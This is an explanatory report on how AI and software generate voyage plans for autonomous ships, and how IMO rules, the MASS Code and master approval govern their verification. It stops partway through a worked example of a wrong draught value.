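# Safety assurance of AI-generated voyage plans for autonomous ships: regulation, verification and human oversight

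## What is a voyage plan, and what changes when a machine writes it?

A voyage plan, or passage plan, is the complete plan for taking a ship from one berth to another. It covers the route, speeds, safety margins, known hazards, the points where the ship must report to shore, and what to do if something goes wrong. Ships' officers have traditionally drawn up these plans, first on paper charts and now mostly on electronic ones. Software can now do much of this work, and some new ships can follow a plan with few or no people on the bridge.

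The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The definition comes from IMO's non-mandatory MASS Code, in effect since 1 July 2026 and printed in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a plan and the system that produces it are safe enough to use. For voyage plans, that work starts from rules that IMO wrote with human planners in mind.

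### Who makes the plan, and what goes into it

On an ordinary merchant ship, the second officer typically prepares the voyage plan and the master, who commands the ship, approves it. *Passage plan best practice* (2026), a guidance note from the marine insurer Skuld, describes this arrangement. The cargo ship Nova Cura followed it in April 2016 on a voyage from the Black Sea through the Bosporus and the Dardanelles to the Aegean, during which the ship ran aground. The Dutch Safety Board (2017), which investigated the grounding, reported that the second officer had planned the voyage before departure.

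Regulation 34 of chapter V of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, places the legal duty on the master. Under the text IMO adopted in 2000, the master must make sure before going to sea that the voyage plan is based on the proper charts and publications for the area. The plan must identify a route that takes account of ships' routeing systems (the sea's equivalent of marked lanes), leaves enough sea room throughout, anticipates all known navigational hazards and bad weather, and respects measures that protect the marine environment. The regulation also bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else from preventing a decision that the master judges necessary for safe navigation. A company that buys planning software therefore cannot require its masters to follow the output against their professional judgement.

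SOLAS leaves the method to IMO's *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (2000), which mariners usually cite as resolution A.893(21). The guidelines are recommendations, but regulation 34 requires the master to take them into account. They divide the work into four stages.

Appraisal means gathering everything relevant to the voyage: the ship's draught (how deep the hull sits), stability and manoeuvring data, the cargo, up-to-date charts and warnings, tide tables, weather, expected traffic and port information. The list also includes "a competent and well-rested crew", because IMO had human crews in mind. Appraisal produces a clear picture of where the dangers are and where the ship can safely go.

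Planning turns that picture into a detailed plan from berth to berth, including the stretches where a local pilot will be on board. The guidelines ask for:

- the intended route on charts of suitable scale, with its true direction, all areas of danger, and any routeing, reporting, traffic-service or environmental zones
- a safe speed for each part of the route, and the places where speed must change because of tide, darkness or the extra depth the hull needs when moving or turning
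- the minimum under-keel clearance (the water left between hull and seabed) wherever depth is restricted
- course alteration points that allow for the ship's turning circle and the tidal stream
- positions where the machinery must change status
- the method and frequency of position fixing, with a backup method, and the areas where accuracy is critical
- the use of reporting systems and vessel traffic services, and considerations of marine environmental protection
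- contingency plans for reaching deep water, a port of refuge or a safe anchorage if the crew has to abandon the plan.

The master should approve the plan and its details before the voyage begins. This list can also serve as a first test for any planner (software that generates or changes a voyage plan). Software that returns only a line of positions has produced a route, the geometric part of a plan. Somebody still has to supply the speeds, clearances, position-fixing methods and contingencies.

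Execution begins once the departure time is reasonably certain. The master then weighs the plan against current conditions, including whether the equipment is working, whether the ship will reach shallow places at the right state of tide, and whether it will pass a danger point by day or by night. If the plan relies on sighting landmarks and fog is coming, the master has to decide whether to attempt that part of the passage. Monitoring is the close and continuous comparison of the ship's progress with the plan, which must be available on the bridge at all times.

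### One leg on an electronic chart

Most of this work now takes place on an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS). IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) describe a system that can, with adequate backup, replace the paper charts that SOLAS requires. An ECDIS combines the ship's position with an electronic navigational chart (ENC), an official database issued by a government or its hydrographic office. Because an ENC is a database of objects rather than a picture, software can test a route against it.

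An invented example shows the main settings. A small cargo ship with a draught of 6.8 m is to sail due east along a coast for 10 nautical miles at 12 knots. The officer marks the start and end of the leg with two waypoints, A and B, and sets a radius for the turn at B because the ship cannot turn on the spot. The charted depth along the leg is 14 to 25 m, and a sandbank lies to the south.

The officer first works out how much water the ship needs. Admiralty (2026), the British chart publisher, gives the usual formula as draught plus required under-keel clearance plus allowances for movement, minus the height of tide. One such allowance is for squat, the sinking of a moving hull in shallow water. If the draught is 6.8 m, the company requires 1.5 m of clearance, and the officer allows 0.5 m for squat and nothing for tide, the result is 6.8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8.8 m.

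That figure determines two settings. The safety depth, here 8.8 m, makes the ECDIS emphasise every charted sounding of 8.8 m or less. The safety contour marks the boundary between safe and unsafe water on the display and triggers the main grounding alarm. It must follow a depth contour in the chart data. If this chart has contours only at 5, 10 and 20 m, the ECDIS uses the next deeper one, 10 m. A patch of the bank with 9.4 m of water would then be on the unsafe side of the safety contour, even though it is deep enough for the ship.

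The last setting is the cross-track limit, the distance the ship may stray to either side of the planned line before an alarm sounds. The officer chooses 0.1 nautical miles, about 185 m. The 10 m contour is 0.3 nautical miles (roughly 560 m) south of the line at its closest point, so the leg looks clear.

Even when a person chooses the route, all of this depends on someone entering sensible values. If the mariner sets no safety contour, the ECDIS uses 30 m. On the invented leg, the whole route would then appear as unsafe water, and the display would no longer mark off the bank. *ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015), a case report from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, describes a tanker with a draught of 7.9 m that went aground with its contour still at the 30 m default. Cartographers decided most of what appeared on a paper chart, but DMAIB, Denmark's marine accident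 investigator, points out that an ECDIS display is dynamic and that the user can customise it. *Facts About Electronic Charts and Carriage Requirements* (2024), a guide from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), says that ECDIS makes planning easier in many ways, but that mistakes are still possible and are likely to be of a different type from those made on paper.

### Plan, replan and manoeuvre

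When people say a ship is "planning its route", they often mean one of three different decisions. These differ mainly in how much time there is to decide and what anyone can know at that point.

| Decision | Time available | Hazards it can deal with | Hazards it cannot deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before sailing | Hours or days | Charted shoals and wrecks, tides, traffic lanes, usual traffic density, forecast weather | Individual ships, uncharted dangers, later breakdowns, weather beyond the forecast |
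| Replan during the voyage | Usually hours | New navigational warnings, a changed forecast, a delay that shifts the tide, a closed port | A ship already on a collision course |
| Manoeuvre to avoid another ship | Minutes | Ships, small craft and floating objects in view or on radar | A route that has left no room to turn |

The MASS Code treats voyage planning, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring as three separate functions. Any one of them can be autonomous while people handle the rest, so a claim that a ship "navigates autonomously" may refer to only one function.

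A collision-avoidance manoeuvre depends heavily on the plan. Suppose the ship on the invented leg, heading east, meets another power-driven ship head-on. Under COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, each should turn to starboard, which takes our ship south towards the bank. At 12 knots, a turn of 30 degrees carries it sideways at about 185 m a minute. Even if the turn itself takes no time, the ship passes the cross-track limit after one minute and reaches the 10 m contour after three. The leg looked clear on the chart but leaves very little room for an ordinary encounter, and in practice that room is what "sufficient sea room" in regulation 34 means. Moving the leg half a mile north would add little distance and give the ship eight minutes instead of three before it reached the contour. A collision-avoidance system, however good, cannot move the leg once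 the other ship is close.

Replanning tends to get less scrutiny than the original plan. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, MAIB (2017), investigated one example, the grounding of the bulk carrier Muros in December 2016 on Haisborough Sand, a North Sea bank about 8 miles from Norfolk, England. The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS shortcuts contribute to grounding* (2018) reports that the master had told the incoming officer at the midnight change of watch to switch to an alternative route. The officer redrew the track on the ECDIS and altered course by a few degrees to follow it, but the new track ran across the sandbank. MAIB found that the revision came less than three hours before the grounding and that the master never saw or approved it. A visual check on a small-scale chart did not show the danger, and the officer ignored the warnings from the system's route check.

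The master had ordered a change of route, which is not the same as approving the resulting track. Under IMO's guidelines, the master should approve the plan before the voyage starts. Later changes need only be consistent with the guidelines and clearly marked and recorded. Consistency with the guidelines probably includes fresh approval, but the text does not say so explicitly. The question of approval arises a few times per voyage on a conventional ship, but it could arise many times a day with a planner that recalculates whenever a new forecast arrives.

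### From weather advice to autonomous execution

Software has had a hand in voyage planning for a long time, and the degree of involvement matters more than the label "AI".

The oldest and mildest form is weather routing. A service ashore combines forecasts with data on the ship and recommends a track and speeds that avoid heavy seas or save fuel. IMO's guidelines already list the availability of such services as an item in the appraisal, and their information as a factor to consider during execution. The second officer still builds the plan, with the advice as an input, and the master still approves it. Both work from the chart, so a mistake in the advice reaches the approved plan only if both miss it.

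Software can also produce the whole plan for a master to review. The required contents and the master's duty stay the same, but the software does the appraisal and the drafting. An officer who builds a plan by hand has to look at every leg on the chart and learns why the track bends where it does, while a reviewer sees only the result. Skuld's claims experience hints that this knowledge matters. In its recent grounding cases, ships had often deviated from satisfactory plans, frequently while the master or chief officer had the watch. None of the cases occurred on the watch of the second officer, who usually writes the plan. This is weak evidence, because Skuld gives no figures and watches differ in traffic and daylight, but it suggests that a machine-made plan has a drawback because nobody on the bridge wrote it. For conventional ships, Skuld recommends that the planner and the approver thoroughly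 brief the whole bridge team. With software as the planner, the master would have to give that briefing without having seen how the plan was developed.

The furthest step is an autonomous navigation system (ANS), which can navigate the ship under specified conditions without human intervention. The MASS Code distinguishes an ANS that receives its voyage plan from one that develops the plan itself. In the second case, the same system may both write the plan and carry it out. A faulty assumption about the ship's draught, for example, could then affect the route, its monitoring and the alarms. Limits that software can test must also replace the judgements that the guidelines leave to the master during execution, such as whether the fog is too thick for the next stretch.

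A person on the bridge does not reliably catch a bad plan. The officer on Muros was following the ship's position on the ECDIS and took no action when the ship crossed the 10 m safety contour. Safety assurance should therefore compare autonomous ships with crewed ships as they actually operate, including their crews' lapses.

### Who approves the ship and its software

When software writes voyage plans, somebody has to approve the software as well as each plan. That task falls to institutions that already oversee conventional ships. A ship's flag state is the state in which it is registered. The flag state's maritime administration (the "Administration" in IMO texts) checks that the ship complies with SOLAS, whose rules bind an individual ship only once the flag state has put them into national law. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and survey ships, and flag states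 often authorise them to issue certificates on their behalf. Under the MASS Code, the certificate for an autonomous ship may also come from either the Administration or an organisation that it recognises.

One new element is the remote operations centre (ROC), a site away from the ship where qualified staff can operate some or all of its functions. When nobody is on board, the master may work there, and so may approve a voyage plan while hundreds of miles from the waters it covers.

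Approval of such systems depends on two kinds of testing. Verification checks whether a system meets its technical requirements, while validation checks whether it is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including in abnormal and adverse conditions. A planner could pass verification but fail validation. For example, if its specification requires routes to keep 1.5 m of water under the keel but makes no allowance for squat, thousands of test routes may all meet the requirement, and a loaded ship following one at full speed could still touch bottom.

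## How do machines produce voyage plans, and how do those plans go wrong?

A planner can search a grid made from a chart, move a simulated ship step by step through forecast weather, follow the recorded tracks of earlier ships, or use a model trained in a simulator or on text. These methods go wrong in different ways, so anyone judging a machine-made plan needs to know which one produced it. Most of the methods produce only a route and speeds, not a complete voyage plan.

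### Searching a grid made from a chart

The software lays a grid over the chart and assigns a depth to each cell. Some programs instead use a mesh of irregular cells, small near the coast and large offshore. The software links each cell to its neighbours and gives every link a weight. It then finds the chain of links from departure to destination that has the lowest total weight.

A common search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which ranks each cell n by a simple sum:

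f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to that cell, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost, often based on straight-line distance. A* always extends the path with the lowest f, so it spends little time on cells in the wrong direction. The older Dijkstra's algorithm omits h and searches in all directions. As long as h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost path on the grid.

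The lowest-cost route depends on the cost function. The ship from the earlier example, which needs 8.8 m of water, has to sail from C1 to C5 on the invented grid below. Depths are in metres, and a bank lies in C3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (north) | 22 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| B | 19 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| C | 17 (start) | 15 | 8 | 15 | 17 (end) |

Distance stands in for fuel. A step along a row or column is 1 unit long and a diagonal step is 1.41. The planner adds a penalty of 3 for entering a cell shallower than 8.8 m, 1 for a cell of at least 8.8 m but less than 15 m, and nothing for deeper water. With w as the fuel weight, the cost of a route is:

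cost = w × distance + penalties

The ship can go straight over the bank through C3 (4 units), along its edge through B3 (4.83 units) or well clear of it through A3 (5.66 units).

| Fuel weight w | Cost through C3 | Cost through B3 | Cost through A3 | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 5.83 | 5.66 | A3, well clear |
| 2 | 11.00 | 10.66 | 11.31 | B3, along the edge |
| 4 | 19.00 | 20.31 | 22.63 | C3, over the bank |

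Doubling the weight given to fuel, as a company might when fuel prices rise, moves the route to the edge of the bank. Doubling it again takes the route across the bank, even though the search works correctly at every setting. On that route, the ship would have 0.7 m of water under the keel after the 0.5 m allowance for squat, instead of the required 1.5 m.

A larger penalty raises the fuel weight, w, at which the route crosses the bank, but it doesn't rule out a crossing. If the penalty for C3 were 100 instead of 3, the route would cross the bank only once w passed about 120. But if the bank were a long bar, one cell thick, and the way round it added 150 units, the planner would cross the bar at a fuel weight of just 1, because the detour would add more than the penalty of 100.

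A hard constraint on depth removes C3 from the grid before the search begins, so the planner cannot choose it at any fuel weight. At a weight of 4, the planner then chooses the route through B3. This route is still close to the bank, because the constraint covers only depth. A second constraint, on distance from the bank, would leave room to turn away from another ship. It would also remove B3, so the planner would choose A3 at every weight. If the constraints leave no route at all, the company learns that it needs to change the draught, the timing or the port.

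Published planners use both approaches. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) removes impassable cells and then minimises distance with A*. *Research and Implementation of Global Path Planning for Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2018) instead multiplies the length of each step by a safety weight, and *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018) adds a weighted risk term to path length. Penalties suit preferences, such as staying farther offshore when this adds little distance, but limits the ship must never cross should be set as constraints.

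Even a hard constraint can use only the depths stored in the grid. A cell 500 m across might hold 20 m of water and one rock with 3 m over it. If the software stores the average depth, or the depth at the centre, the grid may not show the rock as a hazard. Storing the shallowest depth keeps the rock but may mark a narrow channel that ships use every day as impassable. Smaller cells reduce the problem but increase computing time.

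The links between cells can also contain errors. The Arctic planner requires only that the cells at both ends of a link are passable, so a diagonal link can touch the corner of a deleted cell. In the example, the link from C2 to B3 touches the corner of the bank cell. Software also has to turn a staircase of cells into a few long legs that a ship can steer. Each straightened leg then needs to be checked against the chart, because the search tested only the original cells.

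### Weather routing

On an ocean passage, the time and fuel needed for a leg depend on when the ship reaches it. Weather-routing software therefore has to model how the forecast wind, waves and currents will affect the ship's speed and fuel use along the route.

The isochrone method starts with a range of possible headings from the departure point. The software calculates how far the ship would get on each heading in, say, six hours, and joins the outermost positions into a line of equal travel time, called an isochrone. It repeats the process from points on that line until an isochrone reaches the destination, then traces the positions that led there back to the start. The result is the fastest route under the weather forecast used.

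Dynamic programming divides the voyage into stages, with a row of candidate positions across the ocean at each stage. For every position, the software works out the best way to arrive from the previous row and discards the others. The method never has to compare complete routes, and it can vary speed as well as track, which makes it suitable for saving fuel.

Companies buy these tools to save fuel. *BERS* (2026), which presents a new routing algorithm, cites average fuel savings of 4 to 7% from studies that optimise speed and arrival time together with the route. Routing companies report an average of 5.5%, or about $17,700 a voyage for deep-sea bulk carriers. *BERS* also lists safety, time and fuel as goals that a cost function might combine. The optimiser can then trade safety against the other goals, as with the bank in the grid example, unless separate constraints protect it. Constraints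 can also cover matters other than the seabed. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) describes one fuel-minimising method whose constraints include arrival time, the power and safety of the main engine, and maximum speed.

Long time steps create a typical fault, a leg that crosses land. At 12 knots, a ship covers 72 nautical miles in six hours, and an island can easily lie between two positions in deep water, so the software has to test the whole leg.

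A program that keeps only the earliest arrival at each position may discard a route that reaches a shallow strait three hours later, when the tide is high enough to pass. Because safe passage can depend on arrival time, small errors in predicted speed also matter. An error of half a knot adds up to 12 nautical miles in a day, which is an hour's sailing at 12 knots.

These tools are in commercial use. Heerema Marine Contractors cut 2.5 days from an Atlantic transit by its crane vessel Sleipnir, according to *Data-Driven Voyage Optimization Shortens Atlantic Transit by 2.5 Days*, a company release in The Maritime Executive. In October 2026, the ocean-data company Sofar Ocean announced a product that lets masters and shore staff optimise a route with one click and then move any waypoint. MarineLink's *Sofar Ocean Launches Wayfinder Explore Voyage Optimization Solution* (2026) reports that fuel,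 time and cost update after every edit, and that fleet trials were due in the last quarter of the year. Sofar says its ship models are accurate to within 2% for fuel and half a knot for speed on most vessels. A waypoint moved to save fuel still needs a depth check.

### Routes learned from earlier ships

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Years of stored broadcasts show where ships actually go, as well as local habits that are not on any chart.

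To build a planner from those broadcasts, software first splits them into separate voyages. It then groups nearby positions, counts how often ships move from one group to the next, and builds a network with the groups as points and the movements as links. A search method such as A* can then find a route across that network. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) describes early versions, including TREAD, an algorithm that represents traffic as routes between ports, offshore platforms and the points where ships enter or leave an area. A later method condensed 19,009 tracks into a single traffic network.

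A route that other ships have used safely may not be safe for the ship whose voyage is being planned. Suppose coasters with a draught of 4 m cross a bank every day in 6.5 m of water. A network built from their tracks will contain a busy link across the bank, and a ship with a draught of 6.8 m that follows it at low tide will run aground. *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026), which builds a network to fill gaps in ship tracks, stores four attributes for each cell: the median longitude, the median latitude, the number of messages and the number of different vessels. None of these shows whether the water is deep enough for the larger draught.

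A developer can filter the tracks by draught, which crews enter into their AIS sets by hand. Filtering leaves less data, and according to the imputation study, cells with few AIS points give unreliable statistics. The median position can fall on a rock if half the ships in a cell pass north of it and half pass south.

Old tracks also don't reflect a wreck from last month or a traffic lane that has since moved. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Automated Graph-Based Path Planning for Navigating Maritime Traffic*, combine the traffic network with information extracted from navigation charts and then refine the path locally. This is sounder than relying on tracks alone, provided that the chart data can override the traffic data.

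### Planners trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, software controls a simulated ship and receives a numerical reward for each step. Over many attempts, it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The result, called a policy, can choose a direction and speed without searching a whole grid each time.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation*, trained a planner of this type for the Gulf of St. Lawrence in Canada. It chooses directions and speeds on a hexagonal grid, using an AIS traffic network and wind data. As described in the abstract, the reward balances fuel efficiency, travel time, wind resistance and route diversity, but not depth. Protection from shoals would then have to come from elsewhere, most obviously the traffic network, where the draught problem arises again.

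If a reward function omits a hazard, a policy that sails through it scores as well as one that goes around it. More training will not correct this, and the omission will not show up in the score. Including the hazard as a negative reward helps, but enough saved fuel can outweigh that penalty. The same applies to traffic rules, which many maritime planners learn through the reward (*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, 2025).

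Reaching the destination is also a poor measure of safety. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) tested learned policies in simulated anchorages and traffic separation schemes, where ships follow marked lanes. The policies usually reached their goals but often collided with other vessels. An additional step, Predictive Action Refinement, substantially reduced the collisions. The main results may somewhat overstate the policies' performance, because *JaxNaviSim* used the test data to choose which saved version of each policy to report.

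Other models learn by imitation. Offshore Source's *Osaka Metro University Tests Diffusion AI for Autonomous Vessel Navigation* (2026) shows a generated route that closely follows an experienced captain's course through traffic. This is encouraging, but resembling one captain's track does not establish that the route suits another ship or another day.

### Language models that write or edit plans

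A route file is text, so a large language model can write one directly. A boat owner tried this for a trip from Staten Island to Northport, New York, and described the result in the July/August 2026 issue of PassageMaker, a boating magazine. The AI assistant, which the article does not name, recommended a departure time that matched the owner's research on tides and currents, but its waypoints took one route up a Manhattan highway and across an island. The owner complained, and its further attempts were no better. This is one anecdote, but it shows how good advice on timing can make an impossible route seem credible.

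Researchers usually give the language model a smaller job. In *MMP-A\** (2026), which is not about ships, a language model proposes rough waypoints, software deletes any that fall inside obstacles, and A\* completes the path. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025) has the 2023 model GPT-4 put a boat's tasks in order while a separate module plans the path. *Linear Programming-Based Maritime Speed Allocation and Fuel-Cost Efficiency* (Moejiono, Fachrudin and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to set the speeds and a language model only to explain them in a written plan. The master keeps the final decision. The study did not test the explanations on users.

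A simulation study from August 2026 measured how much such support helps. Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, tested the language model gemma4:26b on a 16 kg surface craft and a small underwater vehicle. The model listed manoeuvres, such as moving forward and turning left. A physics-based simulator and an optimiser then set the duration of each one by minimising this cost:

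cost = distance from goal + 0.1 × path length + 100 × obstacle overlap

The surface craft reached its goal in all five missions with no predicted collisions. In a more detailed simulator, it finished 70 to 82% closer to the goal than it did with the language model's unsupported plans. In its 200 planning trials, 197 produced a readable plan, and a geometric fallback supplied the plan in the other three.

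Avoiding obstacles here still depends on a penalty, although a heavy one. The optimiser can change how long each manoeuvre lasts but not the order of the manoeuvres, so it cannot correct a plan that goes the wrong way round an obstacle. Five short missions with a very small craft also provide little evidence about a cargo ship's voyage.

The same model classified map squares as navigable or not for the surface craft, and it was right for 96% of 180 hand-labelled squares. At that error rate, it would misclassify about 16 of the roughly 400 squares it examines per mission.

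Larger tests of chart reading have produced weaker results. *ENC-Bench* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), on 20,490 questions using images of 840 official US charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score on the recognition and decision questions, 47.88%, compared with about 30% for guessing. On whether a ship of a given draught could pass safely through an area, the best model, GLM-4.5V (2025), scored 65.67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A common mistake by Gemini 2.5 Pro was misreading latitudes by about one degree, or 60 nautical miles.

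*ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 77,312 questions from 6,612 charts. Several of the tasks are close to what a route planner does.

| Task | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what a straight line on the chart crosses or enters | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.8% |
| Decide whether chart restrictions permit travel through an area | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 79.6% |
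| Decide whether a chart change is critical for navigation | Ovis2.6-30B-A3B | 62.7% |

On a smaller set of chart changes, supplying the relevant facts about the features and their positions raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.0%. A true but irrelevant fact lowered it to 49.7%. This suggests that, for a planner that reads navigational warnings, selecting the right facts matters as much as having access to them.

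Both benchmarks give the models images of charts without the underlying database. Neither includes the strongest closed models of late 2026, so the scores don't show the best that current AI can do. They do support having ordinary software read depths and restrictions from the ENC and pass the results to the language model.

Models that call such tools can still make mistakes before and after the call. If the model passes on the ship's ballast draught of 5.1 m instead of its loaded draught of 6.8 m, the routing tool may return a route that is too shallow for the loaded ship. A model working from its training data, or from a warning it retrieved yesterday, can miss a notice issued this morning. It can also apply a local speed limit to the wrong class of vessel, or miscopy a correct waypoint into the final text.

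Shipping companies are starting to use AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps. MarineLink's *ZeroNorth Launches Agentic AI Solution for Maritime Operations* (2026) describes Propel, which generates a voyage plan, exchanges messages with the master and updates the plan in response, while staff ashore stay involved. By August 2026, ZeroNorth's own service team had used it for three months, and the company was giving early access to Cargill, Ultrabulk and CMB.TECH. These claims come from the supplier and concern voyage optimisation, so "voyage plan" here may not include everything in IMO's guidelines. Reiner (2026), in the trade overview *AI at Sea*, finds that AI has moved beyond trials into voyage planning, but cautions that the evidence does not yet support some of the marketing.

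### What a reviewer would see

Many of these faults produce a plan that looks normal to the master who reviews it.

| Fault | Where it typically arises | How the finished plan may look |
|---|---|---|
| Small rock lost inside a cell | Graph search | The planner's own depth data show a clear leg |
| Hazard with a penalty but no constraint | Graph search, weather routing, reinforcement learning | The route moves closer to a shoal after someone changes a weight |
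| Software tests only the ends of a leg | Weather routing, straightened grid routes | Both waypoints are in deep water |
| Wrong arrival time | Weather routing | The track is sound, but the tide is too low on arrival |
| Track from ships with less draught | AIS-based routes | The route follows a busy and apparently proven path |
| Hazard missing from the reward | Reinforcement learning | The route is short and efficient, and passes through the hazard |
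| Invented or miscopied waypoint | Language models | The coordinates have the right format, but the point may be on land |
| Stale notice or misread local rule | Language models | The plan cites a real notice or rule, but an outdated or inapplicable one |
| Wrong draught or other ship data | All planners | Route, speeds and clearances agree with one another, but describe a different ship |

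## What do international rules require of a machine-made voyage plan?

International rules set conditions for using a voyage plan, but they neither ban nor prescribe any of these methods of producing one. For ordinary ships, the conditions are still those in SOLAS regulation 34 and IMO's voyage planning guidelines. The MASS Code adds others for ships that navigate autonomously or under remote control. A few sentences in the Code determine how much a master has to do before software may take a ship along a software-generated route.

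### How the Code came about, and which ships it covers

In a scoping exercise from 2018 to 2021, IMO reviewed its treaties to see which provisions would block autonomous ships or fail to cover them. Japan and the Russian Federation's *Introduction of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) operations in IMO instruments* (2022) proposed a voluntary instrument as the next step. The two governments considered a mandatory code essential but expected autonomous ships to be operating before one was ready. Voluntary guidelines would let IMO gather experience in the meantime. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the non-mandatory MASS Code in May 2026.

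The adopting resolution "invites" governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026, and the provisions use "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". A shipowner must comply only if a government makes the Code binding, for example by writing it into national law. IMO (2026) describes the voluntary period as a chance for member states to test the Code before a mandatory version under SOLAS. For now, a "requirement" of the Code is a condition for obtaining a certificate under it.

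The Code covers cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies, and the ROCs that serve them. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or cargo high-speed craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage.

The Code also applies only if the flag state considers that compliance with other instruments would be impracticable or insufficient, and extra automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. If a second officer uses software to draft a plan, and the master checks and approves it on the bridge, the ship can comply with regulation 34 in the usual way, so the Code would probably not apply. It probably would apply if an ANS carried out the same plan with nobody on the bridge. Much of the voyage-optimisation software now in commercial use therefore seems to fall outside the Code.

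The Code supplements SOLAS and COLREG without replacing either. Under regulation 34, a master who works in a ROC must still make sure that the plan is sound. If the ship deviates from a SOLAS rule, the applicant must document the deviation and justify the alternative, and the ship's SOLAS certificate should show any exemption or equivalent arrangement.

### Goals in place of specifications

Part III of the Code, which includes the navigation chapter (chapter 16), has three layers. The first is a goal, which for chapter 16 is "to provide for safe navigation". The second is a set of functional requirements, which specify what the ship's systems must be able to do. The third is a set of expected performances, which are more specific conditions attached to most of the functional requirements. A ship satisfies a functional requirement if its design meets every expected performance attached to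 it. Parts of the design can instead comply with other IMO instruments, as long as the rest meets the relevant expected performances.

The Code's navigation chapter does not set a minimum under-keel clearance, a maximum grid cell size or a required number of test voyages. Planners that search a grid and planners trained by reinforcement learning must meet the same functional requirement, which is to have "a means to ensure that the voyage plan is safe for navigation". This keeps the Code usable as planning methods change, but it leaves the applicant and the flag state to make the hardest decision, which is what counts as an adequate means.

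### Supplied plans and developed plans

Paragraph 16.4.1 has one set of provisions for an ANS that receives its voyage plan and another for an ANS that can develop one. Both sets also apply to remote navigation systems.

| | Plan supplied to the ANS | Plan developed by the ANS |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The ANS has a means to ensure that the plan is safe | The same, taking IMO's voyage planning guidelines into account |
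| Inputs | The ANS confirms to the master that it has received the plan correctly and can validate and implement it | The ANS has access to all the nautical and hydrographic data it needs to appraise and plan the voyage |
| Content | No separate provision | The plan gives the ANS and the master everything they need to execute and monitor the voyage |
| Review | The ANS provides a means to review and modify the plan | The same |
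| Approval | The ANS cannot use or modify the plan without the master's approval, including verification of its correctness | The plan appears in a form that allows the master to approve it |

An ANS that produces only a route and speeds, as most of the planners described earlier do, would not meet the provision on content.

The most important difference is in the approval row. Under the Code, using a supplied plan without the master's approval "should not be possible", so the software must block it. For a developed plan, the Code requires only a suitable presentation. Read literally, this would allow an ANS to display its plan clearly, offer the master an approval button and then set off even if nobody pressed it.

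IMO probably did not intend that. The provision on developed plans refers to the voyage planning guidelines, under which the master should approve the plan before the voyage begins. Regulation 34 also still applies. The Code's chapter on stability mentions "the approved voyage plan" without distinguishing plans by source. The best reading is that the master has to approve both kinds. Even so, the text on developed plans lacks the lock and the express duty to verify correctness, although no person has worked through these plans leg by leg.

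The dividing line also does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. If an optimiser ashore generates a plan and sends it to the ship, the ANS has received a supplied plan, and the lock applies. If the company installs the same optimiser inside the ANS, the weaker wording applies to an identical plan. Nothing in the Code prevents a flag state from requiring the lock in both cases.

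Under an introductory sentence in paragraph 16.4, a ship needs to meet the requirements for a navigation function only when that function is to be autonomous or remotely operated. If an officer on board plans the voyage by hand and an ANS carries it out, voyage planning is neither autonomous nor remotely operated. A literal reader could conclude that the lock does not apply, even though the provision on supplied plans seems to fit this arrangement exactly. The sensible course is to apply the lock whenever an ANS receives a plan.

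The phrase "verification of its correctness" also needs interpretation. The Code's definition of verification covers tests of a ship and its systems, not a master's review of a plan. Here the word more likely refers to checking the plan's contents than to checking that the file arrived intact, because a separate provision already covers correct receipt. The Code does not settle whether the master may rely on a checker, which is separate software that tests a finished plan. In practice, a master with a long list of waypoints will have to rely on one, because checking every leg by hand could take nearly as long as planning the voyage.

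Paragraph 16.4.1 does not require the means of ensuring safety to be independent of the planner. Under other provisions of the Code, fire detection and fire confirmation should be independent of each other, and the means of overriding an ANS should be independent of the systems it controls. Without a similar condition for voyage plans, a planner could test its route against the same simplified depth grid that left out the rock.

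### One generated plan, from draft to approval

These provisions would catch the following error on the small cargo ship from the earlier examples. The ship has a draught of 6.8 m and needs 8.8 m of water. Its ANS develops the plan using a draught of 5.1 m, left over from the previous voyage, when the ship was in ballast. The planner therefore requires only 5.1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7.1 m of water and draws a leg across a patch with a charted depth of 8 m. After allowing for squat, it calculates 2.4 m under the keel, but the loaded ship would have only 0.7 m.

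The ANS has all the charts, tide tables and warnings it needs, so it may well meet the expected performance on nautical and hydrographic data. That data does not obviously include the ship's own draught. But IMO's guidelines include draught in the appraisal, so an applicant who takes the guidelines into account should provide for checking the draught.

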